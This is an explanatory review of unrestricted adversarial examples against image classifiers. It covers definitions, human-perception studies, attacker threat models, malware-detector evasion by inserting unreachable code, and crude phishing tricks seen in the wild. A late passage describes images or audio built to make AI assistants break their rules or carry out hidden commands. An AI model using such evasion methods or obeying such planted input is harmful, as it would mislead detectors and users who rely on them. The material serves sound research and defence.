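# Can People Detect Unrestricted Adversarial Examples, and How Realistic Must an Attack Be?

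## What unrestricted adversarial examples are and what "realistic" can mean

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and return one label from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in it. An attacker might want the classifier to label a picture of a panda as something else. In an unrestricted adversarial example, there is no limit on how much the picture can differ from an original, so the attacker can edit a photograph heavily or generate a new picture from scratch.

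Restricted adversarial examples came first. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a "hardly perceptible" change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the one that most increased the network's prediction error, and it could also fool a second network trained on different data. Despite a decade of work on this weakness, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still treats it as an open problem and attributes it to a severe mismatch between machine and human perception.

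### The small change and what it was supposed to guarantee

A greyscale picture usually stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose an attacker changes three neighbouring pixels from 120, 64 and 200 to 121, 63 and 201. Nobody will see the difference. Researchers measure its size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of differences into one number. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes the three in common use. L0 counts the pixels that differ, here three. L2 is the straight-line distance, here the square root of three, or about 1.7. L∞ is the largest single difference, here 1. A norm-bounded attack may use any altered picture whose distance from the original stays within a limit, usually written ε. Under an L∞ limit of 1, the attacker may change every pixel, but each by no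 more than 1.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained that changing each pixel value by one step can matter because the small changes add up. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, each by ε. The sum then shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If full brightness counts as 1, a single step is 1/255, and with an average weight of 0.01 the sum shifts by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one, and a change equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit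 image was enough to alter a large network's classification of a photograph.

The same argument shows why a small bound looked like a safe definition. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so two scenes that differ by less than that are the same in the file, and a sensible classifier ought to treat them alike. By this argument, the altered picture keeps the original's label and no viewer will notice the change, so nobody had to look at the images to check. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) points out that earlier work assumed the true label was known because the altered picture lay close to one from a labelled dataset. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) calls this use of norms "propagating labels" and adds that some norms do it better than others. Among handwritten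 digits, L0, L1 (the sum of all the differences) and L2 can all put two different digits closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

Strictly, the argument covers only changes too fine for the file to record. Attackers and defenders soon allowed much larger changes, for which both halves of the guarantee fail. Sharif and colleagues changed about 4 percent of the pixels in images of digits, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, to mislead people as well as the model. People then gave the correct digit only 3 percent of the time. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. When they altered digits by hand and let each pixel change by up to 0.4 of the full range, people switched to a new label on 88 percent of the images. One model had been mathematically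 proven to label 87 percent of test digits correctly under any change within that limit. The proof still held, but the hand alterations had changed which digits people saw, and the model agreed with people only 12 percent of the time.

A norm bound also doesn't guarantee that people won't notice the change. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants labelled 50 images as "perturbed" or "clean", half of which had been attacked under a norm bound. They identified 42 percent of the attacked images at a limit of 16 brightness steps and 27.4 percent at a limit of 8. They also mislabelled more of the clean images at the limit of 8, so some of their correct identifications there were probably guesses.

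A norm limit also rules out some images that a person would see as much the same as the original. In an example that Sharif and colleagues discuss, slightly rotating a small photograph changes at least 3,010 of its 3,072 stored values.

Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure that perfectly matches human judgement is as hard as classification itself. Under such a measure, any picture would always lie closer to pictures that people label the same way than to pictures that people label differently. Anyone who had it could therefore classify new pictures without error by copying the label of each one's nearest neighbour.

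### What goes when the bound goes

Song and colleagues proposed dropping the limit on the size of the change, using a stop sign as their example. Under a small bound, an attacker can add stickers or graffiti to an existing sign. Without that bound, an attacker can manufacture a new sign, in another typeface or at a smaller size, as long as drivers still take it for a stop sign. The new sign has no nearby labelled picture from which to copy a label, and there is no reason to expect it to look normal. Anyone who claims that it has a particular label or looks normal therefore has to ask people.

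Song and colleagues showed each generated picture to five paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the majority answer as the true label. Workers could choose "N/A" for pictures that did not look legitimate or belonged to no class. In the same year, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with a stricter rule. Attackers could submit any picture, provided that every human judge agreed it was unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle. An attack succeeded if the model confidently gave the other answer, but models could abstain when unsure. Brown and colleagues noted that without a norm limit around a labelled picture, human judges must assess every submission.

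### Two definitions

Song and colleagues define unrestricted adversarial examples using two labels for a picture x. The classifier gives the label f(x), and people give the label o(x), where o is an "oracle" that stands in for human judgement. The oracle is defined only on a set O of legitimate images. An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x). The definition doesn't refer to an original picture or a distance from one. It includes the older, norm-bounded adversarial examples as a special case.

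Song and colleagues introduce O as the set of images that the oracle can label, but then write that it should represent all images that look realistic to humans. These sets differ because people can label an image correctly even when it looks fake, as their own results show. Against one defended digit classifier, workers gave the intended digit to 86.6 percent of the generated images. When annotators saw a generated image beside a genuine one, they picked out the generated one 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

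Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a protocol for testing whether people notice such images, found the field's usage imprecise and wrote a narrower definition. It starts from an original picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. The attacker transforms x into x′ by some method that no norm limit on the pixels describes. The new picture is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

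1. Semantic preservation: the label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
2. Attack success: the model's label for x′ differs from that human label.
3. Imperceptibility within a tolerance Δ: when people rate how modified a picture seems, the average rating for altered pictures and the average rating for originals differ by at most Δ. Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2 on their rating scale.

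The opening assumptions rule out two kinds of false success. Without them, an attacker could claim success by submitting an unchanged image that the model already misclassified, or by pushing the model from one valid label to another, as with a photo of a dog on a sofa. The definition does admit attacks that allow only small changes to a generator's internal code for an image, because those changes can still alter the pixels a great deal.

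The third condition compares averages over pictures drawn from a source, so it describes an attack's output more naturally than it describes a single image. It also makes imperceptibility part of the definition. Under a literal reading, an attack whose pictures people notice produces no unrestricted adversarial examples, but Fazlija and colleagues, like other researchers, still use the term for the pictures being tested.

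The larger difference is that their definition requires an original image. A picture generated from scratch has no earlier label to preserve and no unaltered version to rate, and Fazlija and colleagues exclude such pictures, they say for simplicity. Song and colleagues coined their definition for those pictures. Usage still varies, and *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which deals with the distance maps that laser scanners produce, describes unrestricted adversarial examples as realistic new inputs generated from scratch. Two papers on "unrestricted" attacks can therefore study entirely different types of image.

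### Label preservation, realism and imperceptibility

The definitions involve three separate requirements for a picture. Label preservation means that people still give it the intended label. Realism means that it looks like a genuine member of the kind of data it imitates. Imperceptibility means that people rate altered pictures as no more altered than untouched ones, within a margin stated beforehand. Authors often substitute one requirement for another. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) requires a change to be imperceptible to human observers, but defines this as leaving the observer's classification and localisation the same. By that definition, a CT scan with a glaring streak across one corner would count as imperceptibly changed if the reader still found the same lesion in the same place.

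An image can keep its label without being realistic in other senses. Everyone would call a cartoon stop sign a stop sign, and an equally clear cartoon of a bird or bicycle could qualify under the rule that Brown and colleagues wrote for those two classes. But the cartoon stop sign would clearly not fit in a set of street photographs.

An attacker might take a photograph of a dog in front of a white wall and turn the wall green. Fazlija and colleagues point out that a background wall looks natural in many colours, while a face or a sky does not, and some attacks choose where to recolour on that basis. The label is still correct because the dog is unchanged, and the picture may well be realistic because green walls exist. Whether the change is imperceptible depends on whether the viewer has the original. Someone who sees only the green version, and must rate how modified it seems, might find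 the colour a little too even and rate it higher than an ordinary snapshot. With the original beside it, the change is obvious at once. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) prefers the word "indistinguishable" for this side-by-side standard, to stress the comparison with a starting point. It is stricter than the condition in *SCOOTER*, under which viewers rate pictures for signs of modification and a change that leaves no signs does not count against the picture.

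An altered picture can also look genuine but no longer match its original label. If an editor replaces the stop sign in a street scene with a flawless speed-limit sign, viewers will think the photograph is unaltered. They will also label the sign "speed limit", so a model that outputs the same label has made no error. The 3 that became a 5 is a simple laboratory example of this.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish two strengths of label preservation. The stricter one requires the picture to keep showing the same particular thing, such as a specific person or boxing match, however badly cropped, while the weaker one allows any picture of the right class, such as any cat. They treat non-suspicious inputs, which only have to look real to a human, as a separate case. Researchers disagree about which of these requirements a given attack must meet, and the answer depends on who is in a position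 to stop the attacker.

### Realistic by the standard of which pictures

People can judge realism only against some set of genuine pictures. Many studies use pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fazlija and colleagues remark that these are older images with low resolution, inconsistent lighting and visible flaws that a present-day viewer may find strange. An adversarial picture that reproduces those oddities matches its source, even if it is a poor photograph. A crisp, evenly lit picture that would look normal on a new phone could stand out among them.

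For this reason, their third condition refers to the source distribution, not photorealism. Viewers will suspect some of the untouched photographs, but the definition subtracts the originals' rating, so an attack is not penalized for faults that were already there. The same reasoning extends realism to data that never resembled photographs. In a collection of cartoons, a cartoon stop sign is genuine, and Fazlija and colleagues mention virtual-reality assets as another example. A judgement of "realistic" against one collection therefore does not carry over to another. Most people cannot make this judgement for some kinds of data, such as laser-range images, because they have little idea what a genuine one looks like.

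### Pictures that look like nothing, and the reverse case

Without a norm limit, adversarial examples can also be images that don't resemble any object. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) produced such images with an evolutionary algorithm, which started from random images, altered them at random, and kept the image that a network had classified with the highest confidence so far for each class. With a digit classifier, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked like television static but that the network labelled as particular digits with 99.99 percent confidence. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool with static, which reached 99 percent confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Images made of regular patterns worked better, with a median confidence of 88 percent. Some contained a feature of their class, such as red stitching on white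 for "baseball", though people would not have named the object unprompted.

Nguyen and colleagues called these fooling images. They are unrestricted in every sense, but they neither preserve a label nor look realistic, so Song and colleagues distinguish them from their own work. Whether they count as adversarial examples depends on whether the definition covers pictures that people cannot label. Tramèr and colleagues give their oracle an extra answer for such inputs, a "garbage class". Under the broad definition they state, a model that answers "lion" where people answer "garbage" has made an error. Song and colleagues only count pictures inside O, which excludes fooling images.

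*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied a reversal of the usual attack, in which the change to the picture must exceed a minimum size and the model must keep its original, correct label. At each step, the algorithm adjusts the picture to raise the model's confidence in that label, and if the picture gets too close to the original, the algorithm moves it away again. Objects turn into coloured noise while the model's label stays the same. Borji had described such images in 2022, and Nie and colleagues extended the method in 2025, but neither paper had measured whether people could no longer recognise the object.

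In the 2026 experiment, participants viewed small photographs of animals and vehicles. They named 85 percent of the untouched images correctly, 63 percent after a moderate change and 8 percent after the largest, while the model stayed at 100 percent throughout. Only five people took part, and the last figure rests on 12 judgements, so the results show a steep fall but say little about its exact size. Random noise of equal size lowered people's accuracy about as much, to 5 percent. The model's steady accuracy is strange, because ordinary noise would be expected to reduce it. A second network shown the noisy versions got about 15 percent right.

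When Tramèr and colleagues slightly altered images of digits, people read a new digit, so the model was plainly wrong. Borji's pictures, by contrast, have nothing left to read, and the model's answer still matches the label on the file. Two standard monitors that rely on a model's own confidence flagged none of Borji's pictures.

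## Deciding whether an attack has to look real

How real an adversarial input has to look depends on who could stop it. An evaluator can work this out in four steps:

1. State what the attacker wants.
2. List every person and program that will handle the input, including those who see it only after the model has answered.
3. For each of them, note when they see it, how closely they look, and whether they have an original to compare it with.
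4. Ask what each could do if something looked wrong, and whether that would cost the attacker anything.

The input only has to be acceptable to the viewers who could stop the attack, by whatever standard they apply.

Gilmer and colleagues discuss a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. A subtle alteration might fool the camera's software, but people can review the photograph, and anyone ticketed by mistake can contest the ticket in court, so a misreading mainly brings a human into the process. The driver would do better with a spray that overexposes the plate in any photograph, because then the reviewer can't read it either. But a police officer who stops the car for another reason sees the plate itself up close. The attack therefore works only if the reviewer can't read the photograph and the officer notices nothing odd about the plate. An average rating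 of how modified the picture looks would not show whether either condition is met.

Researchers have nonetheless proposed general rules, and each has a good argument behind it.

### Passing as unaltered

Fazlija and colleagues require that people rate altered pictures as no more modified than the originals, within a tolerance. This rule is attractive mainly because applying it requires no knowledge of the system under attack. An attack that meets it gets past anyone whose job is to spot tampering, and outsiders rarely know whether a system has such people. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by academics and security practitioners, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) call many working systems "invisible" because ordinary users can't tell whether, when or why the system reacted to them.

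An unnoticed attack may also last longer. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a subtler attack can give the attacker deniability and more time before anyone detects it. Once defenders have collected examples made by a fixed method, they can train a new model on them.

The rule also makes a successful attack more informative. An attacker who succeeds under a strict limit could have succeeded under a looser one, so the result shows a danger that doesn't depend on careless viewers. The rule is less useful for judging defences, because a defence that stops only unnoticeable attacks leaves attackers free to use noticeable ones. Gilmer and colleagues tried noticeable attacks on the best defence for handwritten digits at the time, which was built to resist changes of up to 0.3 of the full range in each pixel. They altered only the background, well away from the pen strokes, so the digit was still easy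 to see, but the model got every picture wrong. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, and typically took about six tries.

It is therefore reasonable to require that an attack be imperceptible when someone claims it is dangerous, but defenders must also withstand attacks that people can notice.

### Agreeing only on the label

Brown and colleagues wrote their rule for defenders. They wanted models that never make a confident mistake, whether the input came from an attacker or arose by accident. A model that confidently labels a picture that clearly shows a bicycle as a bird is wrong, however the picture was made and however odd it looks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) similarly allowed attackers to make large, visible changes, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within a bound, but it required that the changes not disturb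 normal human viewing.

In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a model could abstain on any picture an attacker sent, but it had to classify 80 percent of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, so it couldn't abstain on everything. Attackers would receive the trained model and all its code. One confident error would break a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool.

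At least three people would examine each submission and say whether it contained a bird, or a depiction of one, and then whether it contained a bicycle. Answers ranged from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", and a labeller who chose "definitely" also had to be confident that no other labeller would guess the opposite. If one class was definitely absent and the other might be present, the labeller outlined the largest bird or bicycle and marked true or false whether it was complete, unobstructed and real. A picture counted only if all the labellers were certain about both classes and the object passed these checks and filled at least half the image. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they found an accepted picture ambiguous.

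The contest required some realism. A clear cartoon could satisfy the rule of unanimous labels, but the full instructions exclude cartoons, toys, paintings and sculptures. They accept photorealistic renderings. None of the questions is about tampering, so a photograph of a bicycle under a purple sky would pass if everyone saw a whole, real bicycle in it.

The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two of which made small pixel changes while the third shifted and rotated pictures. Brown and colleagues list a defence by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, submitted in December 2019, that scored 100 percent against all three. Models were allowed to skip 20 percent of the pictures. An undefended network scored 1.6 percent against one of the small-change attacks. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page, the organisers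 were checking the 100 percent result in April 2020 and preparing to launch the full contest. The page lists the contest as still to come, and an index entry updated in December 2025 gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to Brown and colleagues' code.

The perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of how well a defence would handle arbitrary pictures. Brown and colleagues published a trick defence that stopped both small-change attacks completely. It added random noise to each picture and reduced the model's confidence to exactly 0 or 1, which removed the gradual signal the attacks relied on. They planned the open contest because they expected tricks of this kind.

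### Starting from the attacker's aim

Gilmer and colleagues argue that no single requirement fits every attack, and that researchers should derive the requirement from a real system and a plausible motive. They sort attackers into five classes.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A change to a given input that people cannot detect at all | None that they found compelling |
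| Content-preserving perturbation | Any change to a given input that keeps the same particular content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks to people like a real input | A disguise worn past guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or function | Spam, or working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A trick to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition |

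In the first two classes, the attacker must start from a randomly drawn input. In the others, the attacker chooses the starting input or builds one from scratch, as some spammers do with image attachments.

The classes also reflect whether the viewers want the attack to succeed. People watching a pirated boxing match do, and they will tolerate heavy cropping or a recording of someone's television. When someone posts a compromising picture to harass the person in it, the audience neither supports nor opposes the attack, but the victim must be recognisable. A guard at an entrance wants to stop the attack, and is the only one of these viewers with a reason to act on signs of disguise or tampering.

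Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example, in their view. In the cases they examined, an attacker who could not make an invisible change would make a visible one or choose a different starting point. They also propose a simple check called the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits a randomly chosen, unmodified input and hopes the model gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed made some errors on ordinary inputs, so this attack would sometimes succeed. Many of the defences increased the error rate on those inputs, which made the attack more likely to succeed. If such an attack would serve the attacker's purpose, resistance to subtle changes addresses only part of the threat.

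Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this in a separate passage. He argues that security depends less on the number of errors than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that a designer should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

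The approach also relies on facts about the deployment that the researcher may not have. Gilmer and colleagues admit that they sketched their scenarios without full knowledge of the systems involved. Someone who publishes an attack on a general image classifier, with no particular product in mind, can't list the viewers. A strict rule such as imperceptibility helps in that case because it doesn't depend on who the viewers are, but the researcher still can't claim that a real attacker would need to satisfy it.

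### Programs that have to run

A person's first impression is a poor test of an attack on software. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out what an attack must achieve when the input is a real object such as a program. The "problem space" contains these objects, and the "feature space" contains the lists of numbers that a model computes from them.

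Let z be a malicious app and φ(z) = x the numbers that a detector reads from it, such as a 1 or 0 for each permission the app requests. An attacker with knowledge of the detector can calculate a change δ that would make it label x + δ as harmless. With a picture the work is then nearly done, because the attacker can set each pixel directly. With an app, someone still has to write code that produces those numbers. Adding a call to a system function may require other code to supply its inputs, and that code changes further features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features, η. If T is the series of edits, the detector receives

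φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

and η may push the result in either direction. The attacker looks for edits that produce the wrong label under four constraints:

- Available transformations: the attacker can actually make the edits.
- Preserved semantics: the program still passes a set of tests of what it does.
- Plausibility: the object looks, on inspection, like a genuine member of its kind.
- Robustness to preprocessing: ordinary filters and clean-up tools do not remove the changes.

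Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real object can exist only if an attack on the numbers representing it exists. If the attacker also knows edits to the object that can produce every permitted change in the numbers without breaking the other constraints, an attack on the numbers guarantees that a real one exists. That extra condition often holds for images but rarely for programs.

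They define plausibility as passing a set of tests, typically manual ones, and their comparison of earlier work shows that researchers have handled it differently. For one attack on a program that identifies who wrote a piece of code, researchers surveyed developers about whether the altered code looked suspicious. For an attack with PDF files, the file only had to open in a PDF reader. For a Windows malware attack, researchers did not explicitly consider plausibility.

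In their own experiment, Pierazzi and colleagues took slices of code from harmless Android apps and inserted them into malicious ones, behind conditions that are always false when the app runs but that automatic analysis struggles to resolve. The new code never runs, so the malware still works and the phone's user sees nothing odd. Early trials tended to add too many permissions, which could raise suspicion, so the researchers limited each slice to one new permission at most and ruled out any that Android classes as dangerous. Every app that their tool modified without crashing got past both a standard detector and a hardened version of it.

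The claim that these apps look plausible rests mostly on how they were made. Nearly all the added code comes from real apps, and the modified apps install and start on an emulator. This is good evidence that the apps work, but the disguised conditions are artificial, so it is weaker evidence that an experienced analyst who read the code would suspect nothing.

### Does a flaw matter if nobody looks?

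A thief alone with a stolen phone can try to unlock it with even the crudest mask, because no one else is there to see it. A study of whether people find the mask realistic would have no bearing on this attack.

However, it is easy to assume wrongly that nobody will look. Some systems ask a person to check when the model is unsure. The phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied sends uncertain cases to human analysts, so a person will see a web page that only partly fools it. Programs can also catch what the model misses. Pierazzi and colleagues point to an earlier malware attack whose edits left traces that lightweight tools without any machine learning could detect. Such a trace would end the attack even if no person ever saw it. People may also look later, when discovery would still hurt the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe a cheque altered so that a machine reads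 a larger amount. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse the payment, and will do so sooner if the two don't match.

### Does dropping realism leave anything to test?

Attacks are often trivial when any visible change is allowed, as the line drawn across a digit shows, so fooling an undefended model this way achieves little. The same freedom makes the defender's task hard. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, attackers may try many pictures until the model misclassifies one, which Brown and colleagues list among the legitimate methods, so a defence that survived would have passed a real test.

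The opposite worry is that the defender's aim becomes undefined if attacks need not look real. If an attacker may send television static, no label is correct, so "misclassified" has no meaning. The bird-or-bicycle rules avoid this by excluding such pictures. But a system can have a clear aim without labels. A phone's face lock should open only for its owner, so it should stay shut when shown static, a mask or a photograph of a dog. Dropping the realism requirement leaves the aim undefined only when the model must name what a picture shows and there is no rule for pictures that show nothing.

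### A security requirement or a stand-in for the label?

Authors may require realism for security, so that an attack doesn't alarm viewers, or for scoring, to ensure that the picture still has its intended label. In the comparison by Pierazzi and colleagues, the entry for ordinary image attacks gives the same limit on pixel changes under both "preserved semantics" and "plausibility", so a reader can't tell which of them the limit was for. The malware entries separate the two properties. Running the program shows whether it still does harm, while plausibility concerns how it looks.

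The checks in the bird-or-bicycle contest mostly ensure that people agree on each picture's label. For example, the rules exclude a bicycle half hidden behind a hedge, though it is a realistic sight, because labellers might disagree about it. An author who says that pictures must look real should therefore be able to say whether realism would still be necessary if a panel of people had already confirmed every label. If it wouldn't be, the author needs only label preservation and can drop the realism requirement.

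### What attackers have been caught doing

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In later slides, Apruzzese (2023) made the stronger claim that the team found no evidence in the database of real incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples or from gradients, the calculations that tell an attacker which small change to an input will most affect a model's output. But a database of reported failures will miss attacks that nobody noticed, which are the kind an imperceptible method should produce. The few results could therefore mean either that such attacks are rare or that they succeed without being noticed.

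Their second, more direct source was a security company's phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to compare screenshots with known brands. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were crude. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, 13 had no logo and 11 stretched the logo. One misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

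These attackers plainly did not insist that their pages look unaltered, even though the pages had to persuade human victims. The sample is biased, though, because it contains only pages that left the detector unsure and misses any that the detector confidently misclassified. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, which favours visible tricks over subtle ones. They say they cannot be certain how anyone made a given page. The study establishes that visible evasion happens against a working product, but not how much invisible evasion happens too.

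The resources that attacks require help to explain the pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who said that optimising an adversarial example takes few resources compared with engineering a tool that makes "a diverse set of attacks with no obvious watermarks". A watermark here is a pattern that many attacks share. A defender can write a rule against it even if each item would look innocent to a person, so studies that show people one picture at a time may miss the most important trace.

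A 2021 contest gives some idea of how much work it takes to evade detectors without visibly changing a page. Entrants had to modify ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but looked the same on screen. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two specialists, needed only 320 queries to the detectors but took until the last of the 42 days, partly because they waited to see how rivals did. The third-place entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished by day 12. Evasion was therefore possible without changing how the pages looked, but it took expert work that an attacker who uses a blurry logo can skip.

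*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had described as real-world attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. The faults it lists include attacks that would not achieve what a real attacker wants, and demonstrations by academics on real products where it is unclear who would actually carry out the attack.

Later papers mostly repeat the point about gradients without adding incidents. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that attackers might try random changes and keep whatever works, but treats this as a variant of its own gradient-based method. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers systems that monitor network traffic for intrusions, says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used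 gradients to avoid detection. It cites Apruzzese for this, so it shows that the view persists but isn't a second finding. Whether attackers use gradients also doesn't determine whether their inputs look normal, because changes made by hand or by an algorithm can be either unnoticeable or obvious.

### Five cases

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture on Facebook that lures people to a link. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence against this. The first three look for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity, in that order. Only the fourth examines the content, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. If the picture gets through, ordinary users see it briefly, with no original to compare it to. They can report it, but they would do so because of what it shows, whether or not it looks altered. The picture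 must therefore keep its content and remain tempting enough to click, but it doesn't have to look unaltered. An attacker who posts thousands of pictures has more reason to be careful, because Facebook could add a filter rule for a flaw that they all share.

At a staffed face-recognition gate, how real a disguise must look depends on what the guards know. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a list of banned people whose faces the guards have not learned. The guards check that each visitor's face is visible and watch for suspicious behaviour, so a banned visitor can look like anyone, as long as the disguise looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. If the visitor must instead pass as a particular authorised person, a guard may compare the face with the photograph that the system brings up. In that case, spectacles with a printed pattern that fools only the software will fail, and a good prosthetic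 mask that fools both the software and the guard would be a better choice. Without guards, neither standard applies. Because guards see a person walk up, turn and speak, ratings of still pictures on a screen would be weak evidence that a disguise works at a gate.

Suppose an attacker wants driverless cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign. The cars reach the sign first, human drivers and pedestrians pass it in seconds, and a road crew or the police might repair it later. An attacker who needs one crash can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which Gilmer and colleagues call far easier than a subtle pattern and certain to stop the model from detecting the sign. An attacker who wants the danger to last needs a sign that looks ordinary enough that nobody bothers to report it. It can perhaps have the usual scratches and stickers, since passers-by can't compare it with a photograph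 of the original. People don't have to keep reading it as a stop sign, because a sign that also misleads human drivers causes more crashes. Preserving the label that people would give the sign matters here to a researcher who wants to blame the classifier. A car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, as Gilmer and colleagues note, so part of the remedy lies outside the classifier.

A malware attacker wants code to run on someone's device, so the disguise must preserve the malicious function. It must also survive routine preprocessing, because a detector and its clean-up tools examine the file first, often with no person involved. The app must then behave normally on screen, but the user doesn't see the altered bytes. An analyst may read the code if the detector is unsure or if victims complain, but the code needs to look plausible only if that is likely to happen while the attacker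 still needs the malware to go undetected. None of these viewers gives the attacker a reason to limit how many features change. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would accept such a limit, given that they already encrypt and reshuffle their programs.

An image given to an AI assistant could fall into several of these classes, depending on who supplies it. If the attacker uploads the image to make the assistant break its own rules, no one else sees it at the time, so it can look like anything. If a user uploads a picture that the attacker made, perhaps one found on a web page, the user probably glances at it first and reads the answer afterwards, and can then discard the picture or distrust the reply. The picture therefore has to look worth uploading, and the reply must not reveal the attack. If an assistant opens images by itself while browsing the web, no one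 looks at the image first, though a person may still see what the assistant does next.

Gilmer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about audio. They consider a voice assistant that picks up a hidden command in an advertisement and unlocks a security system. The sound has to seem innocent only if somebody is listening and the device doesn't announce what it has done. If the device does announce it, the listener learns of the command however natural the advertisement sounded, and an attacker who accepts that has little reason to avoid a strange noise. Similarly, if an image assistant asks its user to confirm each purchase or message, the user could stop an unwanted action without noticing anything wrong with the picture.

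## Where visible artefacts come from

Artefacts, or visible flaws, could give away an attack that has to look real, and they depend largely on how the attacker made the picture. The main attacks on image classifiers generate a picture from scratch, recolour a photograph, or pass a photograph through a generator that redraws it.

### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues made their pictures with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of neural networks trained against each other. The generator, g, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. The discriminator classifies pictures as generated or genuine, and training adjusts the generator to make this harder. In the version they used, the generator also receives a label, such as "3", and an auxiliary classifier, c, predicts the label of each picture. Training also adjusts the generator so that c's prediction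 matches the requested label.

The attack begins once training is over. It starts from a random list, z⁰, and adjusts the numbers step by step to find a picture that the victim, f, mislabels. Each step tries to reduce a loss, a number that is lower when the picture better suits the attacker:

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two parts count.

L₀ is −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)), which falls as the victim becomes more confident in the wrong label the attacker wants. It doesn't measure how the picture looks, so a neat 3 and a smudge give the same L₀ if the victim labels both as 8 with equal confidence.

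L₁ discourages the search from moving far from its starting point, z⁰. It is the average, over all the numbers in z, of max{|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0}. If ε is 0.1, a number that starts at 0.5 can move to 0.6 without adding to L₁, while a move to 0.9 adds 0.3 to the total before averaging. Song and colleagues included L₁ for variety, because the search might otherwise end at the same picture every time for a given class. It probably also protects quality, since z⁰ is an ordinary random list like those used to train the generator. The search can still move a long way if that lowers L₀ enough, because L₁ sets no hard limit.

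L₂ is −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)), which falls as the auxiliary classifier c assigns a higher probability to the intended label. Song and colleagues hypothesised that c and f make largely unrelated errors, so that lowering L₂ would help keep the picture in the right class. However, the generator was trained to produce pictures that c labels as requested, so c's prediction is weaker evidence of the true class than an independent classifier's would be. L₂ also concerns only the label, and c may assign a 3 with a broken stroke as high a probability as a clean one.

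Song and colleagues used the auxiliary classifier only for house numbers and faces. They set λ₂ to zero in all their attacks on handwritten digits, so the generated digits that annotators could usually pick out came from a search with no second check on the label.

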